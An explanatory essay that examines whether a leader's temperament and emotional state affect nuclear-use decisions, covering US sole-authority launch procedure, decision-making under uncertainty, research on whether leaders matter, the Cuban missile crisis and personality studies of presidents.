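# Leaders' temperament, emotional state and nuclear decisions: what can be judged, and how well

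## Who orders nuclear use, and why temperament is thought to matter

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in nearly all of them the authority to order their use appears to rest with one political leader. In the United States, the best documented case, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, a power that officials and scholars call sole authority. Americans have argued since at least the 1960s about whether particular candidates and presidents have the temperament for it. Temperament here means a person's lasting tendencies in feeling and self-control, such as being quick to anger or steady under pressure. Participants in the argument have included historians of nuclear crises, psychologists who score leaders' personalities from speeches and biographies, political scientists who doubt that individuals matter much in war and peace, and campaign advertisers,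 so the quality of the reasoning has varied.

Whether temperament deserves this attention depends first on procedure: how much the launch system leaves to one person, and how long that person has.

### A launch order, minute by minute

The most demanding case is a warning that Russian missiles are on their way. Bruce Blair described the decision sequence for this case in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He was a former missile launch officer who spent much of his later career campaigning to change the system he described.

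| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
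| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

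The warning system normally checks for agreement between satellites and radar, which work on different physical principles. On Blair's timings, the radar evidence arrives while the president is already deliberating. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior figures should be on the call by then, but would have no vote. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reported that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, key advisers were often not notified in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

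The options are in a book inside the "football", a briefcase that a military aide always carries near the president. Knight-Boyle (2025) recounts in *All the King's Weapons* that Jimmy Carter complained the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, and that planners cut them down to a list that one former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may also choose to do nothing or ask for something that is not on the list, although planners would have time to improvise only a small strike.

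To give the order, the president reads a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". This code shows the war room that the speaker is the president. It does not unlock the weapons, though people often speak of "the nuclear codes" as if it did. The war room then sends a message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles.

The check at the top of the system is on identity. Whitlark (2019) defends sole authority but notes in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* that there are procedures to verify that an order came from the president and few to certify that an attack is justified. Missile crews, unlike the president, must pass a screening program for reliability, and no single officer can fire a missile. But this two-person rule divides the ability to launch, which Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in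 *The Finger on the Button*, distinguish from the authority to order a launch. It is meant to ensure that nobody fires without a proper order. A missile crew underground cannot know why an order came. Five crews control each squadron of fifty missiles and the votes of two are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other three refused.

Senior officers must disobey an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called without any crisis to explain the call, he would have asked what was happening before going further. He thought it implausible that officers would simply comply. The lack of time pressure in such a case would make it easier to ask questions. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, is more guarded. It says that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president, and that legal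 doubts would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Because an order can be legal and still terrible, Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, objects to the whole picture of a "crazy president" who orders a strike out of the blue. He argues that mental illness rarely looks like that, and that the picture leaves out the poor decision, made in a real crisis, that many people around the leader think wrong but still feel bound to carry out. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, had a similar worry. He was not much concerned about a president going mad on an ordinary day, but saw little protection against "the president being erratic in a war".

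### How short the time really is

Estimates of the president's share of the half hour vary a good deal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, puts it at two to three minutes at best. Blair's table gives about seven, though in 2018 he wrote of six or less, after a briefing that might last thirty seconds. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say under ten. Missiles fired from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about fifteen minutes, which would shorten all of these times. All the estimates are reconstructed from procedure. No Cold War false alarm reached the point of a presidential decision, so nobody has timed a president making one in a real alert.

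They also all assume that the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them, though a president need not want that. For *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study done for the Pentagon at the request of Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues interviewed 33 current and former officials and other experts. They concluded that a president can always wait, that launching is a possible outcome of the process rather than the default, and that submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. In their view, a massive surprise attack is the least likely of the cases that might call for a prompt decision. The most likely is a regional war in which an opponent has already used a nuclear weapon, and the president would then have hours or days to decide. Critics of sole authority accept at least part of this. The Union of Concerned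 Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) treats the need for an immediate decision as the exception. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, likewise ranks miscalculation above a massive strike as a present danger.

Blair and the Pentagon's researchers disagree mainly about how much pressure the system puts on the president to launch quickly. Blair wrote that exercises still featured "jamming", the practice of pressing the president to authorize retaliation at once. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said the military had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Chambers and colleagues reply in effect that this is changing. The scripts for the conference call have become more conversational, and training dwells less on the all-out attack. Outsiders cannot settle the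 matter because the exercise records are secret, but it affects which traits matter in a leader. If Blair is right, a leader mainly needs to resist pressure from confident people for a few minutes, whereas habits of consulting and listening over several days matter more if the Pentagon's researchers are right. A leader who has one of these traits may lack the other.

### Where the power came from, and who holds it elsewhere

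Sole authority began as a restraint on the military. Harry Truman had little part in the detailed orders for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described the president's role as "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. The Army chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that no one was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". In July 1948 Truman refused to give the military custody of the weapons, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted the rule that the decision belongs to the president. No statute establishes this rule; the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which people often cite as its source, let the president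 transfer weapons to the armed forces but, as Wellerstein points out, contained no rule on who may order their use.

The reasons for giving the president sole authority changed after Truman, and by 1992 the usual defense was speed. Dwight Eisenhower, fearing that a Soviet attack would come too fast for communications to keep up, gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies. Lyndon Johnson narrowed these permissions in 1968, and the last formal one appears to have lapsed in 1992. Truman's original arrangement rested on the assumption that the civilian would be calmer than the generals, which Wellerstein thinks was probably correct at least through the 1960s.

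Other governments publish much less. Russia's president holds the authority. The defense minister and the chief of the general staff have linked terminals, but outsiders do not know whether the president needs either of them to give an order. In Britain the prime minister decides, and leaves sealed letters aboard the missile submarines in case an attack destroys the government. The French president decides alone. In China, authority lies with the top party leadership and the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, under unpublished rules. India and Pakistan formally give the decision to collective bodies. India's is a political council under the prime minister. In Pakistan's, the service chiefs sit beside ministers, and the army is widely believed to carry the most weight. These formal arrangements are little guide to how far one member dominates a council.

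### Choosing when the odds are unknown

Decision theorists separate choice under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, as in roulette, from choice under uncertainty, where the chooser does not. The economist Frank Knight made the distinction familiar in 1921. Deciding how to respond to a missile warning is mostly a choice under uncertainty.

Let p be the probability that the warning is real. Let M be the harm of launching when there is no attack, and H the extra harm of holding back when there is one. Launching has the lower expected harm only if pH is greater than (1 − p)M, or p is greater than M/(M + H). Once p is known, the choice depends only on how bad one judges each mistake to be. If a mistaken launch were fifty times as bad as a mistaken delay (an invented number), the president would need to be more than 98 per cent sure that the warning was real.

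But no one knows p. The president hears "high confidence", and there is no way to convert that phrase into a frequency from the historical record. In 1979 a test scenario loaded into the American warning system simulated a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip did much the same. Such cases provide some evidence of how false alarms arise, but there has never been a real attack to compare them with. No one knows how an opponent would respond to a limited strike either, and in a regional war that is the more pressing unknown.

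Irreversibility is also a reason to wait, even when the odds look equal. Nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight, while waiting keeps the choice open as better information arrives, first from radars and then from whether there are explosions. But delay can also do permanent damage if the silos are destroyed or the president is killed, and Chambers and colleagues count failing to strike in time as a second kind of miscalculation, alongside striking on false information. The harm from waiting therefore depends on how much the surviving submarines and a surviving chain of command could still do.

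Two leaders given the same briefing might reasonably differ about p, M and H, and about how to act when they cannot quantify any of them. Personality could influence these judgments.

### The argument from temperament

People use "temperament" to refer to lasting temperament, passing emotional states and stress. Lasting temperament was at issue in 1964, when campaign commercials invited voters to doubt that Barry Goldwater was steady enough for the presidency. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, saw the same theme return with Donald Trump's candidacy in 2016. An emotional state is what a person feels at a given time. When Truman halted the atomic bombing on 10 August 1945, he told his cabinet, according to Henry Wallace's diary, that "the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible". His horror accompanied restraint, but Japan had offered to surrender that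 morning, and it is impossible to say whether the feeling or the offer weighed more in his decision. Stress is the bodily and mental response to demands that a person feels they may not be able to meet. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan imagined having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen and asked, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?"

A leader's health and age are separate from temperament, though either might affect a decision. Bunk's *The President's Weapon*, an excerpt from a longer essay, mentions Eisenhower's heart attack, John F. Kennedy's secret medication and the advanced age of Reagan and Joe Biden.

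All or nearly all of the following premises must be true to support the claim that a leader's temperament is a matter of nuclear survival and that voters or officials should act on their judgment of it.

1. One person's choice can decide whether a state uses nuclear weapons. American procedure allows this. Whether a real crisis leaves the leader much to choose is a historical question.
2. Leaders differ in lasting ways that affect such choices. The American record gives some reason for doubt. Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, found that presidents were by and large horrified by the plans for total nuclear war, and that those who made nuclear threats still sought to avoid nuclear use.
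3. Passing states, such as anger, fear or exhaustion, affect these choices too.
4. We know which dispositions make the choice better. "Calm" is the usual answer, and it may be the right one, but deterrence depends on threats that an opponent believes.
5. Observers can measure these dispositions from outside, without the leader's cooperation.
6. The people doing the judging are not merely expressing their politics.
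7. The measured difference changes the risk of nuclear use by enough to justify acting on it, whether by voting differently or by supporting limits on sole authority.

Each of these premises can sound like common sense, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treated them as independent, should be only about 48 per cent sure that all seven are true. They are not really independent, and the premise about passing states could be false without undermining the case for attending to lasting temperament. If it were true and the premise about lasting differences were false, the sensible response would be to worry about sleep, time pressure and who is on the call under every president.

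## Whether it matters who the leader is

American procedure leaves the decision on nuclear use to the president alone, but a different president might make the same decision. If the danger, the war plans and the advisers would lead almost any president to the same choice, even large differences in temperament would have little effect on the risk.

### The case for circumstances

The debate over whether leaders matter is much older than nuclear weapons, and Jones and Olken (2005) summarize the range of views in *Do Leaders Matter?*. Tolstoy thought famous leaders were labels that people attach afterwards to events no individual could have influenced. Marx thought leaders had some choice, but only among options that history had already fixed. Thomas Carlyle explained history largely by the acts of a few great men. Max Weber took a middle position, arguing that individuals can matter a great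 deal where bureaucracy and custom do not constrain them.

Political scientists who study war have mostly explained it by circumstances rather than by who the leader is. "Realists" hold that states respond to outside threats, and that different leaders would respond to the same threat in much the same way. Byman and Pollack, who reject this view, wrote in 2001 that many of their colleagues believed domestic politics, institutions and the lack of any authority above states "drown out the small voices of individual leaders". Advisers may further limit a leader's choices, since they select the facts and options that reach the leader.

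The only use of nuclear weapons in war fits this picture fairly well. When Franklin Roosevelt died of a stroke in April 1945, Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb. He inherited a nearly finished weapon and a war in which American bombers were already burning Japanese cities. The atomic attacks would go ahead unless he intervened, and it is hard to think of a plausible president that year who would have stopped them. But Truman did intervene on 10 August, when he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, which nothing in the procedure required him to do.

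The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the favorite example of leaders losing control of events, the outbreak of war in 1914. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) recounts his argument that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up control rather than lost it when he stopped trying to prevent the war after weeks of strain. Other historians contest this reading. In the same discussion, Pauly and Rose McDermott make a similar point about nuclear crises. They argue that theorists of brinkmanship tend to treat escalation after an accident or a false warning as automatic, even though someone still has to decide how to respond. That person may not be the head of government. Aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962, the decision lay with the ship's officers.

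### Jervis's question

A leader mattered if someone else in the same position would have acted differently, but nobody can observe what that other person would have done. The political scientist Robert Jervis raised this problem in the title of a 2013 article, *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* He also suggested roughly where to look for differences. As Good Authority, a political science site, explains his idea, leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine, and also when the "room is on fire", because then everybody runs. Between these extremes, several options look reasonable, and different people will often choose differently.

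A missile warning is as urgent as a burning room, but the right response is much less obvious because the president does not know whether the attack is real. A regional war that unfolds over days clearly belongs in the middle ground. Jervis's reasoning therefore suggests that who the leader is matters to some extent in both cases, but it only indicates where differences between leaders are likely and does not measure them.

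Differences between leaders are hard to measure because there are so few cases. There have been perhaps a dozen serious crises between nuclear-armed states, depending on how one counts, and none ended in nuclear use. Suppose that ten leaders each went through one crisis, each with a 5 per cent risk of nuclear use. The chance of getting through all ten without nuclear use would be about 60 per cent. If five of the leaders instead carried a risk of 1 per cent and the other five a risk of 9 per cent, the chance would be about 59 per cent. A record of no nuclear use is therefore almost equally likely whether the leaders were all alike or some were nine times as dangerous as others.

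Historians can still reason carefully about particular cases by imagining a different leader in the same situation and asking what that leader had said and done about similar problems. They can also compare successive leaders who faced much the same conflict. Elizabeth Saunders's *Leaders at War* does this for American presidents and military intervention. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo, a scholarly discussion network, reviewers were skeptical of the book in various ways but agreed that it showed how much individual leaders matter. However, the book covers decisions about conventional force, which offer more cases to compare than nuclear decisions do.

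### Deaths in office as natural experiments

Comparing a country before and after a change of leader is misleading, because the change often has causes of its own, such as a recession or a lost war. Jones and Olken avoided much of this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of a heart attack has little to do with the state of the economy. They found 77 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 and could use 57 of them.

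Jones and Olken compared economic growth in the five years before each leader's death with growth in the five years after. If leaders did not matter, growth should change no more than it usually did in that country. The changes varied about 31 per cent more than normal. From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another (roughly, a good leader compared with an average one) adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. China grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent after his death. The statistical support for the overall result is moderate, and one of their two main tests narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. The support is stronger for the 29 autocrats in the sample. Jones and Olken detected no effect on growth for the 22 democratic leaders, which is close to what Weber would have expected.

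The two economists also looked for changes in armed conflict, using a scale that runs from no conflict to wars with more than 1,000 deaths a year, and found nothing unusual after leaders died. This is the result most relevant to nuclear weapons, and it doesn't support the claim that leaders matter. But it is also weak evidence against the claim, because wars are rare and, as the economists acknowledge, 57 leaders' deaths may be too few to reveal an effect.

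Later research has complicated the growth result. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a test designed to separate leaders' effects from chance more reliably, and again found that political leaders have effects, particularly outside democracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, pointed out that we can learn little about a particular leader from evidence that leaders matter on average. When they estimated each leader's contribution separately, few contributions were statistically significant, and autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a significant one. Both results can be true, because growth may vary so much in many autocracies that any one ruler's contribution is hard to detect. Anyone judging a single president faces this harder problem of assessing an individual leader, with much less evidence than decades of growth figures.

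Assassination attempts provide another near-random comparison. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader, and compared what followed the successful and failed attempts. Countries whose autocrats were killed were more likely to move toward democracy. The killings also affected the intensity of small conflicts already under way. This is some evidence that individual leaders affect violence, although part of what followed may have been a reaction to the killing rather than the result of having a different leader.

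### Backgrounds, wars and the bomb

Some political scientists have asked which kinds of leader start conflicts. Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, recorded the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. One explanation is that people learn in combat how much harm war does, while those who choose to lead rebellions are already unusually willing to take risks.

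Horowitz and Stam, with Cali Ellis, extended this work to other parts of leaders' lives in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015). Serwer's (2016) review, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, argued that the book "should have been unnecessary", since everyone knows that leaders matter to decisions about war. Even if that is so, many specialists had built their theories on the opposite assumption. The greater weakness of such studies is that countries do not get their leaders at random. A country that expects a war may choose a combative leader, and researchers will then attribute to the leader a war that would have happened anyway.

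Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied which leaders try to acquire nuclear weapons. Among 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, they identified 41, in 16 countries, who actively pursued the bomb. Former rebels were 542 per cent more likely to do so than other leaders, after allowing for alliances, wealth, recent civil war and the type of regime. Their explanation is that people who have fought for control of a state value its independence highly, distrust allies' promises of protection and have learned that taking risks works. Their clearest case is Mao, who feared that countries without the bomb would have to obey those that had it.

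The headline figure needs some care because even in the 1980s, when the gap was wide, rebels were pursuing nuclear weapons in only about 8 per cent of their years in office, against 2 per cent for others. The 41 leaders also did not make 41 independent decisions. Of the 29 whom Fuhrmann and Horowitz classify as former rebels, seven were French leaders who held office within five years of one another and seven were Yugoslav. The French leaders inherited a program from one another in a country whose political class had come out of the wartime Resistance. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's result still holds when they drop the French leaders, when they count only the start of a program, and when they compare leaders within the same country. This makes the finding hard to dismiss, although it rests on only 16 countries.

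In *Rebel With A Bomb*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) later applied their model to Ukraine, which agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory. They estimated that the probability of Ukraine seeking nuclear weapons that year was 9 per cent under its actual president, Leonid Kuchma, and would have been 38 per cent under an otherwise identical former rebel. This counterfactual estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else about Ukraine would have been different if a former rebel had won power there.

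Jacques Hymans studied far fewer leaders in more depth. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) he examined Argentina, Australia, France and India, and argued that the decision to build the bomb depends on how a leader conceives of the nation. The leaders most likely to want it are "oppositional nationalists", who see their country as threatened by an outside enemy and fully equal to it. The threat produces fear and the sense of equality produces pride, and in Hymans's view a leader needs both to make such an expensive and uncertain decision. His theory can explain why countries with similar technology and enemies chose differently, which realists find difficult. But with only four countries it is hard to rule out other explanations. A conception of the nation is also a set of beliefs, so his theory could be right even if temperament made no difference.

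None of these studies is about nuclear use, because the only two nuclear attacks in history took place three days apart under the same president, which leaves no variation to explain. Studying which leaders seek the bomb is a poor substitute. A weapons program takes years and involves many people, whereas an order to fire could take minutes. The motives may also differ, since a leader who wants the bomb for protection against invasion has no obvious reason to fire it first. Charles de Gaulle and Mao, for example, both badly wanted the bomb but never used it.

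### Kennedy on 27 October 1962

The best evidence about one leader's choice in a nuclear crisis comes from the Cuban missile crisis, because John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings with his advisers. By Saturday 27 October 1962 they had been discussing the Soviet missiles in Cuba for eleven days. That morning Nikita Khrushchev publicly offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States withdrew its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In the afternoon the group learned that a Soviet anti-aircraft missile had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

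Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. Several advisers now wanted to carry out that attack, and the Joint Chiefs recommended a much larger air attack by Monday, with an invasion to follow. Kennedy put off the reprisal to see whether the next day's flights came under fire. He also kept bringing up the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, arguing that the United States would be in a poor position if it went to war after refusing a trade that most people would think fair. Most of his advisers disliked the trade, largely because they feared its effect on America's allies. That evening, with the agreement of a smaller group, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador privately that the United States would remove the Jupiters. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw his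 missiles.

This is good evidence that the choice was open and that Kennedy's own judgment settled it. An agreed policy, the military's advice and much of the civilian advice all favored a reprisal, and American aircraft could have carried one out, but none took place because Kennedy did not want it yet. That afternoon's events count against the view that advisers and standing plans leave a president little to decide.

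It is much harder to say what a different president would have done. Lyndon Johnson, the vice president, was in the room, but his remarks were inconsistent. At one moment he treated the offer of a trade as better than what the group had feared, and at another he warned that trading away the American position in Turkey would wreck American foreign policy. Richard Nixon, who had lost the 1960 election by fewer than 120,000 votes, had by his own account advised Kennedy in April 1961, as the Bay of Pigs landing was failing, to find a legal pretext and send American forces into Cuba. This suggests that Nixon would have been more likely than Kennedy to strike in 1962. But if Nixon had been president in 1961 and had followed his own advice, he might have overthrown Fidel Castro, and there would then have been no missiles in Cuba. Predicting what he would have done that afternoon therefore requires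 assuming that his first 21 months in office would have led to the same crisis.

The advisers who favored striking don't reliably show what another president would have done either. An adviser can press for an attack knowing that someone else will weigh the consequences, and might well hesitate if the decision were his own. Kennedy leaned toward an air strike on 16 October, the first day of the discussions. His temperament presumably did not change over the next eleven days, but he heard the objections to a strike and found something to try first, the naval blockade. If he had been forced to decide within an hour on 16 October, he might have bombed Cuba.

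The tapes also don't show where a reprisal would have led. The Americans did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired on the U-2 without Moscow's permission, or that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons. If, to use invented numbers, another president had been 40 percentage points more likely to order the reprisal, and one reprisal in twenty would have ended in nuclear use, changing the president would have added two percentage points to the risk of nuclear use. The tapes help a little in estimating how much more likely another president was to order the reprisal, but hardly at all in estimating how often a reprisal would have ended in nuclear use.

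### Rulers who face fewer checks

If individuals matter most where institutions are weak, they should matter most in personalist regimes, where the party, army and other institutions do little to constrain the ruler. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that such regimes are especially dangerous when they have nuclear weapons, because their rulers' errors of judgment meet less resistance. She discusses four such errors. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy warrants. The planning fallacy is underestimating how long one's own projects will take and how much they will cost. The illusion of validity is trusting a prediction because the evidence for it makes a coherent story. The prominence effect is letting the value that is easiest to defend, such as protecting one's own population, override everything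 else, including enormous harm to others.

Her explanation of why personalist rulers should be worse is plausible. They do not have to persuade a coalition, so they have less reason to think slowly. They choose advisers for loyalty, and those advisers are too frightened to correct them. They reached power by trusting their instincts and continue to trust them. Her main example is Vladimir Putin, who she says expected the war in Ukraine to last three days.

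The evidence McDermott cites, however, is mostly about people in general. In one war-game experiment, overconfident players were more likely to attack, but the players were not rulers. Several of her other examples come from the United States. Jimmy Carter, tired of his secretary of state's objections to the plan to rescue the American hostages in Iran, held the decisive meetings when he knew the secretary could not attend. She also cites research that found overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials. To show that personalist rulers are more biased, or that their biases do more damage, she would have to compare them with other leaders who faced similar choices. She does not, so her central claim is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

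Other research gives this idea some support. The studies of growth that found larger effects among less constrained leaders suggest that one ruler's choices matter more in such regimes. Jessica Weeks, whose work McDermott cites, found in 2012 that personalist dictatorships start more military disputes than dictatorships in which a civilian party elite can hold the leader to account. This evidence is about how regimes behave, and unchecked bias is only one explanation that fits it. Others fit equally well, for instance that these rulers lose less personally when a war goes badly, or that ruthless people are more likely to win power there.

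Checks might not always make a nuclear decision safer. They help when the people around the leader see the danger more clearly than the leader does. But on 27 October 1962, much of the pressure for an attack came from the advisers, and the president resisted it.

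## Temperament: lasting traits and what they predict

A leader's own judgment can settle a crisis without temperament playing much part. Eighteen months before the Cuban missile crisis, confident planners had misled Kennedy about the Bay of Pigs landing, and in 1962 he read Barbara Tuchman's account of how governments stumbled into war in 1914. Either experience might have made him distrust a plan for a quick air strike, whatever his temperament. The argument from temperament holds only if leaders differ in lasting ways and those differences affect what they do in a crisis.

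### What temperament is not

A trait is any lasting difference between people in how they tend to think, feel or act, and temperament covers the traits that concern feeling and self-control. In campaigns people use the word much more broadly, to include skill and moral character. A president who has never attended a briefing on the war plans might stay calm throughout a warning call but choose a large strike, believing it to be a small one. This president lacks skill, which a few afternoons of training might supply. Moral character is also separate from temperament. Kennedy deceived the public about his health and his wife about other women, but he was patient under pressure in October 1962.

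Ideology is easy to mistake for temperament because beliefs also last. In 1963 Goldwater suggested letting NATO commanders use small nuclear weapons on their own authority. This was a policy position that a calm person could hold, though critics took it as a sign of recklessness. Eisenhower, whom few people called reckless, had already secretly given some commanders similar permission. Punitive attitudes, which are associated with support for nuclear strikes in surveys of the public, fall somewhere between belief and temperament.

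A diagnosis of a mental disorder usually requires serious distress or trouble functioning, not just an unusual temperament. In *The Psychological Assessment of Presidential Candidates*, Renshon (1996) treats candidates' psychological health and their character as separate subjects. Abraham Lincoln's life supports this separation. As a young man he had depressions so severe that friends feared he would kill himself, yet as president he was known for his patience with his generals and cabinet.

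### Traits as matters of degree

Psychologists usually describe personality with five dimensions, called the Big Five. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and a liking for excitement, while agreeableness covers trust, modesty and readiness to give way. Conscientiousness is self-discipline and care, emotional stability is resistance to worry and anger, and openness is interest in new ideas and experiences. The questionnaire used in much of the research on presidents has 240 items and divides each dimension into six narrower "facets". Everyone has a score on every dimension, and most people are near the middle.

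Narcissism and psychopathy can also be treated as matters of degree. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld compared psychopathic traits to height and weight, which everybody has to some degree, according to the science news site ScienceBlog. Clinicians diagnose narcissistic personality disorder as either present or absent, but Harden (2021), in *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration*, instead studies "grandiose" narcissism, an inflated view of oneself together with a drive to promote and protect it. In Big Five terms, it is roughly high extraversion with low agreeableness. "Vulnerable" narcissists also feel entitled, but they are brooding and withdrawn.

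Psychopathy has at least two parts. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) describes them as fearless dominance, which combines boldness and charm with little anxiety, and impulsive antisociality, which includes poor self-control, manipulation and blaming others. Among the 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush, scores on the two were almost unrelated. Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on fearless dominance but only slightly above average on impulsive antisociality, so the researchers would not call him a psychopath.

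Watts, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, found that the average president scored 0.78 standard deviations above the general population on grandiose narcissism, which would be higher than roughly 78 per cent of people. In his foreword to Renshon's book, Alexander George quotes an explanation from the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin, that the traits most dangerous in people with power are also the ones that best help them win it. If Gaylin is right, voters will rarely have the option of a modest candidate.

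### Predicting one act and predicting many

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research in *Personality and Assessment* and concluded that the correlation between trait scores and behavior in a particular situation was rarely above about 0.3, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of his evidence came from the 1920s, when researchers gave schoolchildren many chances to cheat and found that a child who cheated on one test often did not cheat on another. Many psychologists thought Mischel had shown that situations govern behavior and that personality is largely something observers imagine.

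The best-known reply came from Seymour Epstein in 1979. He had students record their feelings and actions every day for several weeks. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over about two weeks predicted each other well. Averaging helps because whatever is peculiar to each occasion tends to cancel out. If a trait correlates r with each single act, and the acts have nothing else in common, its correlation with the average of n acts is r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²)/n). A trait that correlates 0.2 with one act will correlate about 0.71 with the average of 25 acts and 0.90 with the average of 100. A trait can therefore predict the average of many acts well, as Epstein argued, even if it predicts single acts poorly, as Mischel argued.

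A nuclear order is a single act, so there are no other acts to average it with. The leader would also give it in a situation unlike any in which observers have seen him. Mischel himself later found, with Yuichi Shoda and others, that children at a summer camp behaved in stable ways that depended on the situation. One child might regularly lash out when other children teased him but stay quiet when an adult scolded him, while another might do the reverse. Likewise, a politician who loses his temper with reporters may be quiet and careful on a call warning of an attack, and one who is calm with reporters may not be. Only behavior in similar situations would show how a candidate would react, and very few candidates have been in one.

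The difficulty is smaller in a regional war that lasts for days. A president would make dozens of choices about whom to consult, which reports to believe and how to answer an opponent's message. Impatience could affect many of these choices and gradually narrow the president's options, even if it did not predict any single choice well.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behavior that goes with the trait, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent includes the effects of the situation and of other traits, errors in measuring this one, and luck. A trait with a correlation this small can still matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that one leader in a hundred would launch in a certain crisis, and that an underlying readiness to launch follows a bell curve and correlates 0.2 with impulsiveness. The chance of a launch would be about 0.9 per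 cent for a leader of average impulsiveness and 2.5 per cent for one who was two standard deviations above average. The risk nearly triples, but a prediction that the more impulsive leader would launch would still be wrong 97 times in a hundred.

### Bold and narcissistic presidents

Much of the statistical evidence on presidents' traits comes from one set of ratings. Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer had 121 biographers, journalists and other scholars fill in a personality questionnaire on presidents they knew well. The 177 ratings average about four per president, but six presidents had only one rater, and agreement between raters was moderate. They asked raters to describe each man in the five years before he took office, so that his record as president would not affect the scores. But a biographer who knows about Watergate may still read deviousness back into Nixon's earlier life.

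Lilienfeld et al. and Watts et al. compared these ratings with surveys in which historians judged the presidents' performance, and with events such as impeachment. The table gives the percentage of variation associated with each trait. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Fearless dominance | Grandiose narcissism |
|---|---|---|
| Overall greatness, from 12 surveys | 4.3* | 2.7* |
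| Crisis management | 4.4* | 2.4* |
| Willingness to take risks | 5.4* | 4.5* |
| Foreign-policy accomplishments | under 1 | under 1 |
| Avoiding crucial mistakes | 1.5 | under 1 |
| Impeachment resolutions in Congress | under 1 | 2.3* |

The 4.4 per cent figure for fearless dominance and crisis management corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. These effect sizes are rough. Both teams divided a test statistic by the 177 ratings, and dividing by the 42 presidents instead would make every figure about four times as large. Watts and colleagues also tested 40 outcomes for grandiose narcissism. About two would look significant by chance alone, and the result for crisis management was only just significant.

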